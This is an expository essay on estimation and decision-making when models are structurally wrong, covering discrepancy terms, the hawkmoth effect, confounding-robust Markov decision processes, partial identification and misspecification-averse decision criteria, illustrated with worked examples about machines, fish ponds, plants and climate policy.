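In 2001 the statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way to estimate parameters while admitting that the model is wrong. In simplified form, they write

observation = model output at the best parameter values + discrepancy + measurement noise

The discrepancy is the error that would remain with the model's parameters at their best values. It is an unknown function of conditions such as place or temperature.

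Jenný Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 what happens without this term. They imagined a machine that turns effort x into work. The model leaves out friction:

model: work = θx
truth: work = 0.65x / (1 + x/20)

The true efficiency θ is 0.65, but no value of θ can bend the straight line, so the error is structural.

Suppose someone measures the work at 11 evenly spaced efforts from 0.2 to 4, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A least-squares fit of the line will typically give θ = 0.563, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.560 to 0.565. With 61 measurements over the same range, the interval shrinks to between 0.564 and 0.566, but the estimate is just as wrong. At an effort of 6, beyond the measurements, the first fit predicts 3.38 units of work, but the machine delivers 3.00.

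Adding a discrepancy term removes the false confidence, but the measurements determine only the sum of model and discrepancy. An efficiency of 0.563 with a small discrepancy fits the measurements as well as an efficiency of 0.65 with a discrepancy that reaches −0.43 at an effort of 4. The choice between them depends on what the statistician assumes about the discrepancy, and a common assumption is that it is a smooth random function centred on zero. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan found that this assumption gave wider intervals but still a biased estimate of θ. Such a function also returns to zero far from the measurements, so the forecast there returns to the uncorrected line.

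They did better by adding facts about friction, such as that the loss is zero at zero effort and increases with effort. Suppose the statistician knows something stronger, that the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the effort. Fitting θx − cx² to the same 11 measurements gives θ = 0.641, with an interval from 0.631 to 0.651 that includes the true value, and predicts 2.94 at an effort of 6. The improvement comes from knowing the form of the loss, which the measurements alone did not supply.

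Climate projection is extrapolation of this kind, and modellers know little about the form of the discrepancy. The Met Office estimated the discrepancy for its 2009 projections of the British climate using the differences between its own model and other centres' models. This method misses any error that all the models share. In many studies, modellers instead use a single allowance for structural error when deciding which settings to reject. Prévost and colleagues say that this allowance amounts to the modeller's judgement. The modeller may reject good settings if the allowance is too small, and will keep bad ones if it is too large.

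Yang, Semie and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models*, tested the effect of tolerating structural error in an American atmospheric model, with 34 parameters and an initial ensemble of 100 runs. This pushed the parameters towards values that compensated for the error. Yang and colleagues instead drop any observation that no parameter setting can match and rely on neighbouring regions, where the model is less wrong. This protects the parameter estimates but does not correct the model's errors on the dropped observations.

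### Small structural errors in nonlinear models

The friction example is gentle, because a small error in the law leads to a moderate error in the forecast. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014), Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith argue that nonlinear systems can be much less forgiving. Their example is a pond in which x is the fish population as a fraction of its maximum. The model's value for the next period is

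m = 4x(1 − x)

and the true value is slightly different:

next x = m − 0.02m(1 − m)

The correction never exceeds 0.005. Starting from a population of 0.1, the two laws give:

| Period | Model | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 0.307 |
| 5 | 0.585 | 0.508 |
| 7 | 0.113 | 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.402 | 0.004 |

Forecasters usually allow for error in the initial measurement by running the model from many nearby values. Suppose they know the initial population to within 0.0001. By period 8 the model's forecasts lie between 0.36 and 0.44, but the true values are all below 0.011, so the probabilistic forecast gives zero probability to every outcome that can happen. Frigg and his co-authors show that someone who sets betting odds from such forecasts can go bankrupt, and they doubt that detailed climate probabilities for decades ahead are a sound basis for decisions. They call this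 sensitivity to the form of the law the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, which is sensitivity to initial conditions.

Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Eric Winsberg replied in *An antidote for hawkmoths* (2019). They accept that model error can behave like this, but find no good argument that it commonly ruins forecasts faster than ordinary chaos does. They also object that theorems about structural stability do not settle how quickly forecasts from similar models diverge. A law is structurally stable when the paths under any slightly altered version of it can be matched to the original paths by a continuous relabelling. The pond's two laws can be matched in this way, yet their forecasts diverge within eight periods, which supports the objection.

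They are also right that an example cannot establish how common the effect is. Even in the pond example, how much structural error harms the forecast depends on how precisely the forecaster knows the initial population. If that population is uncertain by 0.005 instead of 0.0001, ordinary chaos spreads the model's own forecasts over the whole range from 0 to 1 by period 8, so structural error can make them little worse. The harm also depends on what is being forecast. The long-run average population is 0.5 under the model and about 0.4975 under the true law. Climate projections mostly concern averages over decades, so the failure at period 8 is a poor guide to their reliability.

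That reassurance does not hold in general, because long-run behaviour can also be sensitive to small changes in the model. If the 4 in the model is replaced by 3.82, the population fluctuates chaotically, but at 3.83 it settles into a repeating cycle of three values. Frigg and his co-authors are therefore right on the point that matters most for a guarantee: a small error in the law does not by itself imply a small error in the forecast. Anyone offering a guarantee has to show that the forecast error is small for the particular quantity and length of time.

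A robust forecaster could do this for the pond by allowing any error of up to 0.005 in each period, whatever its cause. From an initial population of exactly 0.1, the possible values run from about 0.25 to 0.33 in period 3 and from 0.39 to 0.77 in period 5. The true population is always inside the band, but by period 8 the band covers every possible value, from 0 to 1.

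## Learning from records with a hidden common cause

The two laws for the fish pond soon predicted different populations, so a forecaster who kept counting fish would have found the error. Records of past decisions, however, can hide a structural error permanently. A model can match such records exactly and still give the wrong risk for an action, because the people who chose that action did so for reasons the records leave out.

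### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process models repeated choice. At each step the system is in a state s, the decision maker takes an action a, and the system moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and yields a reward r. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its value is the expected total reward, with later rewards usually discounted by a factor γ per step.

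In 2005 Iyengar and, in a separate paper, Nilim and El Ghaoui replaced the single P with sets. For each state and action, the robust version has a set 𝒫(s, a) of possible distributions over the next state, which is a credal set if it is closed and convex. The best value V that a policy can guarantee satisfies a worst-case Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) (r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)) ]

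For each action, an imaginary adversary picks the worst distribution in the set, and the decision maker takes the action whose worst case is best. A computer can find V by starting from any guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Grand-Clément (2026) shows in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that each pass reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous value.

The adversary here chooses separately for every state and action. Sets that allow this are called rectangular, because a rectangle likewise contains every combination of its permitted horizontal and vertical coordinates. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, object that rectangular sets can be very pessimistic when the same factors affect transitions from several states.

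Suppose a convoy must cross two mountain passes under a single weather front. Snow blocks the first pass with probability p and the second with probability 0.5 − p, where p lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The chance of getting through both is (1 − p)(0.5 + p), which is never below 54 per cent. A rectangular set lets the adversary choose p separately for each pass. With p = 0.4 at the first and p = 0.1 at the second, the chance drops to 36 per cent, which is a valid lower bound but one that no single value of p can produce.

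Keeping the link between the passes makes the general problem much harder. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known. The best policy may also have to depend on earlier steps, since they can provide information about a shared number such as p.

Modellers typically let 𝒫(s, a) contain every distribution within some distance of the frequencies in their records. If they base that distance on sampling error, the set shrinks as records accumulate. Grand-Clément notes that the resulting policy is at least as likely to achieve its guaranteed value as the set is to contain the true transition probabilities. Normally the set remains likely to contain them as it shrinks, but a hidden common cause can reduce that probability to nearly zero.

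### Records that mislead

Suppose the operators of a plant choose between action 1 and action 0 every hour. A hidden condition u, such as a rattle that the operators can hear but the log omits, is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Action 1 causes harm with probability 0.02 when u is 0 and 0.30 when u is 1, so the operators take it with probability 0.9 when u is 0 and 0.1 when u is 1.

Operators take action 1 in half of all hours, and in nine out of ten of those hours u is 0. The records therefore show a harm rate after action 1 of

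0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

Now suppose a manager or an automatic controller imposes action 1 in every hour. The two values of u are then equally common, and the harm rate is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%

A hidden condition that influences both the choice and the result is called a confounder. The 95 per cent interval for action 1's harm rate runs from about 4.6 to 5.0 per cent with 50,000 records of that action, and from 4.78 to 4.82 per cent with five million. A robust decision process with uncertainty sets of this size would certify that action 1 meets a 6 per cent limit on harm.

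*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) separates the statistical claim that the data give a precise estimate under the assumed model from the claim that this model is strong enough to recover the effect of imposing an action. The two claims tend to be merged in such an interval, but the 50,000 records support only the statistical one.

Medical data can also have a hidden common cause. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, discuss a decision process for type 2 diabetes that other researchers built from insurance claims and whose state is a measure of blood sugar. The model leaves out kidney function, which affects later health. Clinical guidelines recommend different treatments for patients with kidney disease, so kidney function probably influences doctors' choices too.

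An experiment would solve the plant's problem. If the manager imposed action 1 during 1,000 randomly chosen hours, the interval would run from about 13.7 to 18.3 per cent, far more useful than the interval from five million records. The experiment would also cause harm in about 160 of those hours. An agent that can act and observe has other options, including online learning with set-valued models. Where acting is too dangerous or unethical, the analyst has only the records.

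### Bounds that allow for the hidden condition

The economist Charles Manski proposed asking what the records imply without any assumption about how people chose. In half of the hours the operators took action 1, and 4.8 per cent of those hours ended in harm. Nobody saw what action 1 would have done in the other half. If q is the harm rate it would have had there,

harm rate if imposed = 0.5 × 4.8% + 0.5 × q

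Since q can be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, the imposed harm rate lies between 2.4 and 52.4 per cent. (The true q is 27.2 per cent, which gives a harm rate of 16 per cent.) This is partial identification, which means the records narrow the answer to a range that more records would not shrink. The width of the range always equals the share of hours without action 1, so the range is least informative about actions that people rarely took.

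A sensitivity model narrows the range by limiting how strongly the hidden condition can influence the choice. In Zhiqiang Tan's version, knowing u can multiply or divide the odds of an action by at most Λ. The overall odds of action 1 in the plant are 1 to 1. If Λ is 9, the odds given u lie between 1 to 9 and 9 to 1, so the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

To get from this limit to a harm rate, the analyst reweights the records. Hours with u = 1 make up half of all hours but only a tenth of the records of action 1, so each of those records should count five times. In general, the correct weight is

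(overall probability of action 1) / (probability of action 1 given u)

This is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, when u is 0, and 0.5/0.1, or 5, when u is 1. The analyst cannot see u, but the limit on Λ means that every weight lies between 0.56 and 5, and the weights must average 1. In the worst case, every harmful record has a weight of 5, so the harm rate is 5 × 4.8% = 24%. In the best case, each has a weight of 0.56, and the rate is about 2.7%. In both cases, the harmless records can take weights within the limits that bring the average to 1.

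| Assumed limit Λ | Range for the imposed harm rate | Contains the true 16%? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no confounding) | 4.8% | no |
| 3 | 3.2% to 9.6% | no |
| 9 | 2.7% to 24% | yes |
| none | 2.4% to 52.4% | yes |

Any Λ below about 5.7 excludes the truth, and no one can tell from the records which Λ is right. In a second plant, u is 1 in 24 per cent of hours, and action 1 always causes harm in those hours and never in the rest. Operators take action 1 in a tenth of the hours when u is 1 and in about 63 per cent of the others. This plant's records also show action 1 in half of all hours and harm in 4.8 per cent of those, but imposing action 1 in every hour would cause harm in 24 per cent of them. The records would be the same again in a third plant where operators choose by tossing a coin and imposing action 1 causes harm 4.8 per cent of the time.

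Analysts therefore choose Λ by judgement. Bruns-Smith and Zhou recommend comparing the hidden variable with recorded ones. In a study of lung cancer prevention, for example, an unrecorded variable is unlikely to matter more than whether the patient smokes. The comparison makes the assumption easier to discuss, but the assumption is still about something nobody measured. In the plant, the assumption would fail if the log recorded only trivial details and the operators relied mainly on the rattle.

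### Causal models as credal networks

The plant has one hidden variable and two recorded ones, so its bounds are easy to derive by hand. *Structural Causal Models Are (Solvable by) Credal Networks* (Zaffalon, Antonucci and Cabañas, 2020) gives a general method. A structural causal model has a graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects, and an equation that determines each recorded variable from its causes. All the randomness comes from hidden variables. The paper proves that, for a wide class of these models, the records restrict the distribution of each hidden variable only through linear equations. The distributions that satisfy these linear equations form a credal set. The result is a credal network, a network of variables with credal sets in place of exact probabilities.

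In the plant, the hidden variable must determine which action the operators choose and what each action would do. Harm could follow from neither action, from action 1 only, from action 0 only, or from both. Combined with the two possible choices, these four cases give eight kinds of hour. In the records, operators choose action 1 and it causes harm in 2.4 per cent of hours, and they choose action 0 in 50 per cent. The records do not show how many of the action 0 hours would have been harmful under action 1. The total share of hours in which action 1 would cause harm is therefore between 2.4 per cent, if none of them would, and 52.4 per cent, if all of them would, as in Manski's calculation.

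In a larger model, the graph can add information that narrows the interval. Zaffalon and colleagues use the standard example of a clinical trial in which some patients do not take their assigned treatment. Their reasons may be related to their health, but the assignment was random and affects health only through the treatment. Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl showed in 1994 that the treatment's effect on the probability of the outcome must then lie between −0.23 and −0.15, so it is negative even though the hidden variable is unrestricted. If the graph and the records together determine an answer exactly, the credal network's interval shrinks to a single number.

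Exact calculation on credal networks is NP-hard in general. Zaffalon and colleagues could handle tree-shaped models with up to 141 recorded variables by using an approximate method with a one-minute limit. An analyst can also supply the graph without equations by letting the hidden variable range over every possible equation, as in the example with eight kinds of hour.

### Many decisions in a row

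Bruns-Smith and Zhou turn the sensitivity model into a robust Markov decision process. If people took action a in state s with frequency π, the set 𝒫(s, a) contains every distribution that satisfies

π + (1 − π)/Λ ≤ p(s′) / (recorded frequency of s′) ≤ π + Λ(1 − π)

for each next state s′. With π = 0.5 and Λ = 9, the limits are again 0.56 and 5. The sets are rectangular, so the worst-case Bellman equation applies. When there are only two actions the bounds are as tight as the assumptions allow, and with more actions they are valid but may be loose.

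The method requires the hidden condition u to be memoryless, meaning that once the recorded state is known, the past gives no further information about u. A rattle that comes and goes at random every hour meets this requirement, but a permanent defect in the machine does not. If u never changes and the manager imposes action 1, the chance of harm in the first hour is 16 per cent. If harm occurs, u is probably 1, and the chance in the second hour is 28 per cent, which is above the 24 per cent bound. If no harm occurs, the chance is 14 per cent. Because the risk now depends on history, no set of transition probabilities for the current state and action describes it correctly. An analyst who applied the bound hour by hour would conclude that four harmful hours in a row have a probability of at most 0.33 per cent, but the true probability is 0.41 per cent.

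Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, had derived the tightest possible bounds on long-run average reward under a similar condition. They thought this condition also allowed for fixed traits, such as a patient's socioeconomic status, but Zhou's later paper with Bruns-Smith treats fixed traits as a typical violation unless the recorded state contains good proxies for them. The example of the plant with a permanent defect supports the later view.

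A violation of this kind can show up in the records, unlike the size of Λ. Operators who took action 1 in one hour take it again in the next 82 per cent of the time if u never changes, and 50 per cent of the time if u changes at random every hour. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that the hidden condition is memoryless exactly when the recorded states and actions pass a test of the Markov property. Their proof assumes, among other things, that separate dependences do not happen to cancel out. If the data fail the test, an analyst can add past states to the current one, which helps if the memory is short. For fixed traits, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise measuring more variables or using a model with an explicit hidden state.

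Dropping the memoryless assumption can make guarantees much weaker. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, compared bounds on four standard test problems with confounding in the first step only. In one of them, a new policy scored −15.7 without confounding and the old policy about −18.2. Under the assumption that the environment draws the hidden variable afresh each step, the new policy's guaranteed score was −16.0, enough to show that it was an improvement. An earlier method that allows persistent variables guaranteed only −64.5. That method also uses a stricter definition of Λ, but its bound on this problem was still unusable when Bruns-Smith gave both methods the same value of Λ.

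Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid having to choose Λ by building Manski's bound into the Bellman equation. Whenever the recorded action differs from the one under evaluation, their method assumes the lowest possible reward followed by the worst next state. For a single hour in the plant, counting harm as −1, this gives

0.5 × (−0.048) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.524

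which is the 52.4 per cent bound again. Over many steps the bound becomes very cautious. If people took the policy's action half the time, the calculation has a chance of only 1 in 1,024 of getting through ten steps without using the worst-case assumption.

A neural-network version of the cautious method was tested on twelve Atari games. In Pong, a strong player supplied the records, and a mask hid the opponent from the learner. The strong player tends to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so the records make centre shots look better than they are. Standard learning methods never found an effective policy from these records. The cautious version beat the standard methods in all twelve games, which suggests that a very loose bound can still rank actions usefully. The model draws a new value of the hidden variable at each step.

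### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain conditions, an agent cannot avoid these problems by learning robust behaviour directly, without a causal model. They consider an agent that makes a single decision in an environment described by a causal graph with probabilities. An intervention then changes the environment, for example by fixing a variable or shifting its value, and the agent is told what has changed. If the agent chooses optimally after every such intervention and every random mixture of them, its choices determine the whole causal model of the variables that influence its reward, including variables it cannot observe.

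The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose the agent in the plant can take action 1 or shut down, and a shutdown causes harm 20 per cent of the time whatever u is. Let an experimenter set u to 1 with probability m and otherwise make action 1 harmless. An optimal agent switches to shutting down when m passes 2/3, which shows that action 1 causes harm with probability 0.20 ÷ 2/3 = 0.30 when u is 1. Next, the experimenter sets u to 1 with probability m and to 0 otherwise. The switch now comes at 9/14, and the equation

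5/14 × (harm rate when u is 0) + 9/14 × 0.30 = 0.20

gives a harm rate of 0.02 when u is 0. Both numbers come from the agent's choices alone, without anyone observing harm.

If an agent's expected reward is within δ of the best possible, its choices determine an approximate causal model. The model's errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may omit weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose nearly optimally after such interventions.

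The theorem's assumptions are strong. The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and the list of variables must include all common causes, though the agent need not see them. The best decision must depend on the environment. The theorem also excludes a negligible set of finely balanced environments, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of the reward but not its average. The agent's decision must not affect the reward by changing the environment, which rules out Markov decision processes in which actions change the state. Richens and Everitt expected that this last restriction could be removed. According to the title of a later paper, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), the result holds "even under mediation", where mediation means an effect of the decision on the reward through the environment.

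The theorem does not imply that training on records will produce a causal model. It implies that records alone are not enough to learn the correct one in the plant, where different causal models leave the same records. If a shutdown causes harm 20 per cent of the time, imposing action 1 is better in a plant where it causes harm 16 per cent of the time, but worse in one where it causes harm 24 per cent of the time. A learner that has only the records must behave the same way in both plants. Whatever it does, even if it chooses at random, its rate of harm will be at least 2 percentage points higher than necessary in one of them.

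### A place for the hidden variable

All of these sets represent a hidden common cause u without requiring the analyst to know whether it is a rattle, a smell or a colleague's warning, or how many values it has. The analyst still has to draw a causal graph in which something unrecorded may influence both the action and the result.

The graph also includes assumptions about the future. Manski's bounds hold only if imposing action 1 leaves u unchanged and future hours resemble past ones, although they are often described as free of assumptions. If the plant ages and u is 1 in nine hours out of ten, the harm rate from imposing action 1 rises to 27.2 per cent. That is outside the range for Λ = 9, even though 9 was the correct factor for the operators who made the records. Manski's wider range still contains 27.2 per cent, but it would not contain the resulting rate if the harm rate at u = 1 also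 rose to 60 per cent. Li and colleagues' method takes its lowest reward and worst next state from the model, so it does not cover harms outside the model's outcome space.

If the analyst leaves the hidden common cause out of the graph, the credal network treats the operators' choice as unrelated to what action 1 would do. The imposed harm rate then equals the recorded one, and the interval from 2.4 to 52.4 per cent shrinks to a single value, 4.8 per cent.

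## Decision rules that distrust every model on the list

In the plant with the rattle, the analyst could bound the effect of a hidden common cause only by allowing for it in the causal graph. Economists have looked for a decision rule that also guards against errors nobody has allowed for. Under such a rule, the decision maker starts with a list of models, accepts that all of them may be wrong, and also considers every other probability distribution, giving each less influence the further it is from the list.

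### Structured and unstructured models

Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, distinguishes misspecification from two milder kinds of uncertainty. Under risk, the decision maker relies on a single set of probabilities. Under ambiguity, the decision maker has several models and assumes that one of them is right. Ellsberg's urn involves only ambiguity, because the only unknown is the split between two of its colours. Formenti calls this a luxury seldom available in decisions about war, disease or the economy.

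Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a criterion for decisions under misspecification. The decision maker has a set Q of structured models, each with a scientific or economic rationale, such as the climate models a government consults. Every other distribution is an unstructured model, which has no rationale of its own and serves only to test a decision against errors in the structured ones. In terms of losses, the criterion gives each action the value

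V = max over all p of [ expected loss under p − min over q in Q of c(p, q) ]

and the decision maker takes the action with the lowest V. The cost c(p, q) is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. An imaginary adversary again picks the worst distribution, but now pays for leaving Q, and pays more for going further.

In the most convenient version, the cost is λ times the relative entropy

R(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x)/q(x) )

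This is the average evidence against q in one observation drawn from p, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A lower λ makes departures cheaper and so expresses more fear of misspecification. The value then simplifies to

V = max over q in Q of λ log E_q[ exp(loss/λ) ]

where E_q is the average under q, so computing it requires only the structured models. If Q contains a single model, this is the "multiplier" criterion that the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced in 2001, building on robust control. Hansen and Sargent later extended it to several models, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues derived the general form from axioms about rational choice.

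Take the water tank again. An overflow costs 1,000, and the structured models put its probability between 0.01 and 0.05. The value of running the tank without protection depends on λ:

| λ | Overflow probability the adversary picks | V |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 5% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 5.5% | 52.4 |
| 1,000 | 12.5% | 82.4 |
| 300 | 60% | 257 |

With λ at 1,000, the adversary raises the expected loss to 125 but pays 43 for the departure, which leaves 82.4.

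### What plain worst-case choice assumes

The first row of the table is the ordinary worst-case expectation over Q. The working-paper version of *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) proves that the relative-entropy criterion always approaches this value as λ goes to infinity and the fear of misspecification vanishes.

The 2025 version also calls a decision maker misspecification neutral if they find one action at least as good as another whenever the first has no higher expected loss under every model in Q. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, among decision makers who satisfy the paper's axioms, the neutral ones are exactly those who use plain worst-case choice over Q.

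Suppose the operator can rent an overflow basin for 60. Without the basin, expected flood damage is 50 or less under every structured model, so a worst-case operator doesn't rent it. An operator with λ at 1,000 values the loss from an unprotected tank at 82.4 and rents the basin. Renting is the worse choice under every model on the list, but this operator does it out of fear that all of them are misspecified.

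A credal set made only of substantive models therefore protects against choosing the wrong model from the list, but makes no allowance for the truth being outside it. Adding all the mixtures, as a credal set must, does not help. For example, a mixture of climate models that all hold the ice sheets fixed also holds them fixed. Making no allowance for a truth outside the list is reasonable for someone with good grounds for thinking the truth is on it. Without such grounds, a worst-case calculation can look cautious while assuming, without support, that the list contains the truth.

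A credal set can also include unstructured models, for example every distribution within some distance of Q. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (Andrews, Li and Shang, 2026) treats this as a legitimate way to guard against misspecification, one that goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964. It does not fit the axioms of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, one of which requires a penalty on every unstructured model, because a set of this kind puts no penalty on the models it includes. That seems a reason to regard the axiom as optional. The practical question for either approach is which distributions the adversary can reach.

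### Harms that every model rules out

Suppose a model gives some harm a probability of one in a million. Raising that to 1 per cent costs

0.01 × log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.082 nats

If the model gives the harm a probability of exactly zero, the first term divides by zero and the cost is infinite.

A relative-entropy ball contains every distribution within a fixed number of nats of a model. With a radius of 0.1 nats, the ball allows these probabilities of harm:

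| Probability in the model | Highest probability in the ball |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| one in a million | 1.2% |
| one in a trillion | 0.47% |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.045% |
| 0 | 0 |

The exact probability a model gives the harm matters surprisingly little, as long as it is positive. Entering one in a trillion protects against a harm rate of nearly half a per cent, while entering zero gives no protection, however large the ball is. If Q has several models, the relative entropy needed to reach the harm is finite when at least one of them gives it a positive probability. If none does, no relative-entropy ball around them includes the harm.

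A modeller can assign a tiny probability to every harm that comes to mind. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but the resulting bound depends on the invented probability and a chosen radius. The method also covers only harms that the modeller has thought of and included in the outcome space.

The infinite penalty comes from one axiom, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call objective Q-coherence. If two actions have the same consequences with probability one under every structured model, the decision maker must be indifferent between them. Suppose the tank's outcome space does include contamination, but every model gives it probability zero. The operator must then be indifferent to receiving a free filter that matters only when chemicals get in. Few operators who doubted their models would accept that. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that their main theorem holds without the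 axiom, and that the penalty for an event with zero probability can then be finite.

### Moving probability to new outcomes

One example is Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. *An econometrician's guide to optimal transport* (2026) explains that if a distribution lies within 0.1 of a reference, its outcomes can be paired with the reference's so that the average gap is at most 0.1. A ball of radius 0.1 therefore lets 1 per cent of the probability travel a distance of 10, or 10 per cent a distance of 1.

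Suppose a model predicts that the tank will be at exactly 95 in an hour. Probability has to move more than 5 units to reach an overflow, so this Wasserstein ball caps the chance of overflow at 2 per cent. Every distribution in a relative-entropy ball around the same model gives overflow zero probability. *Optimally-Transported Generalized Method of Moments* (2025) lists the ability to compare distributions on different points as an advantage of Wasserstein distance. Another advantage is that moving probability farther increases the Wasserstein distance more. Relative entropy ignores how far probability moves, so it treats an overflow by 1 unit and an overflow by 50 the same if the model gives them the same probability.

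The choice of distance then becomes an assumption about the world, and *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) treats it as a substantive one. If the operator adds the concentration of farm chemicals to the model, someone has to decide how far clean water at level 95 is from poisoned water at level 95, and data on clean water do not determine that distance. If the distance is 1, the ball of radius 0.1 allows a 10 per cent chance of poisoning, but if it is 100, the ball allows only 0.1 per cent.

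The bound can also become useless when harm grows faster than distance. Moving a probability of 0.1/d over a distance d uses 0.1 of the budget, however large d is. If harm equals the square of the distance, that move adds 0.1 × d to the expected harm, which can grow without limit unless the range of outcomes is limited.

In a Wasserstein ball, probability can move only to points in the chosen space. Obłój and Wiesel, who use such a ball for price changes, note that the modeller can restrict the space so that prices always stay positive. That restriction would have excluded the price of the main American oil futures contract in April 2020, when it closed below zero, though it seems harmless for most assets.

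### Choosing the size by what data can detect

Both kinds of ball need a radius, and the penalty version needs a λ. Hansen and Sargent, with Evan Anderson, proposed setting these values by how hard the models are to tell apart. Suppose an analyst with n observations chooses whichever model fits better, the original or the adversary's worst case. The detection-error probability is the average of the analyst's chance of choosing wrongly when the original model is true and when the worst case is true. It is 50 per cent when the data don't help to distinguish the models, and near zero when they make the error easy to detect. Hansen and Sargent adjust λ until this probability is fairly large, typically 10 or 20 per cent, so that the adversary can choose only errors that the analyst could plausibly have missed.

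This gives λ a meaning people can discuss, and it makes the set shrink as records accumulate. Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, quoted by Obłój and Wiesel, described the errors they had in mind as "small in a statistical sense", but such errors may still cause great harm.

Suppose the original model gives a one-in-a-million chance of harm each hour, the rival gives 1 per cent, and the hours are independent. The analyst has 100 hours of records and will switch to the rival if they show a single harm. If the rival is true, there is a 37 per cent chance that the records show no harm and the analyst wrongly keeps the original. The opposite mistake almost never happens, so the detection-error probability, which averages the two error rates, is about 18 per cent. The two models are close by the usual standard, yet the rival's expected harm is ten thousand times the original's. With 1,000 hours of records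 and a detection-error threshold of 10 per cent, the rival can still have a harm rate of about 0.16 per cent, which is 1,600 times the original.

A detection test can also mislead in the opposite direction, by flagging errors that may not matter. With enough records, a 1 per cent error in average demand becomes obvious, though it may have no bearing on whether the tank overflows. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote the statistician George Box, who thought it wrong to worry about mice "when there are tigers abroad". Statistical distance measures how easily an error can be detected, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. The plants with the rattle are an extreme case because they leave identical records, so no amount of those records would lower the detection-error probability below 50 per cent.

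### A climate policy that allows for wrong models

In a preliminary draft titled *A Deep Learning Analysis of Climate Change, Innovation, and Uncertainty*, Barnett, Brock and colleagues (2023) apply the relative-entropy penalty to a model of the world economy. A planner divides output between consumption, dirty capital that produces emissions, clean capital that is less productive at first, and research that makes a clean breakthrough more likely. The planner's equations have too many variables for the usual grid methods, so Barnett and colleagues solve them with neural networks.

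The planner starts with lists of possible climate models, damage curves and breakthrough outcomes. Nine models of the carbon cycle and 16 of temperature combine into 144 climate models, and the main calculation uses their average, 1.86°C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Somewhere between 1.5 and 2°C of warming, the planner discovers which of several damage curves is the true one. A breakthrough may leave clean productivity unchanged, raise it by half or double it.

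The planner then distrusts these probabilities. Where an event would change welfare from v to v′, the adversary multiplies its rate of arrival by

exp( −(v′ − v)/ξ )

where ξ plays the part of λ. Barnett and colleagues compare ξ = 0.1 with an infinite ξ, which means no fear of misspecification. At 0.1, an event that lowers welfare by 0.1 becomes 2.7 times as likely, and one that lowers it by 0.3 becomes 20 times as likely.

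Research spending starts at between 2.5 and 3.5 per cent of output across the two cases. The planner who fears misspecification spends more on research throughout the 30-year simulation, and emissions grow more slowly under this planner. Investment in clean capital rises only slightly. The adversary's largest relative change is to make the breakthrough less likely, and the planner responds with more research, not less, to recover some of the lost probability.

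These results show that distrust can change policy in a direction that is hard to guess. The distrust is also limited, because the adversary multiplies the listed rates and a rate of zero stays at zero. In the planner's equations, the change in damages cannot occur below 1.5°C, so the planner cannot prepare for one at 1.4°C, whatever the value of ξ.

The adversary can also change the trend in temperature and in the growth of capital. This covers slow, persistent errors whatever their cause, much as the band of possible level changes did for the tank. The adversary cannot change the size of the random fluctuations around the trend. In a continuous-time model, their size could be calculated exactly from a perfect record over any interval, however short, so even a slightly different size has infinite relative entropy.

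### The objection that the size is arbitrary

An analyst can use detection errors to discuss λ, but someone still has to choose the threshold, and that choice can greatly change the result. For a one-in-a-million event with a loss of 1,000, the relative-entropy criterion values the risk at 0.0017 when λ is 1,000 and at 309 when λ is 50. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that if the set of possible errors is too large, the analysis may offer little of value.

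One reply is that a penalty, unlike a ball, does not need a boundary. Andrews and colleagues point out that the criterion implies a bound for every possible truth P:

expected loss under P ≤ V + cost of P

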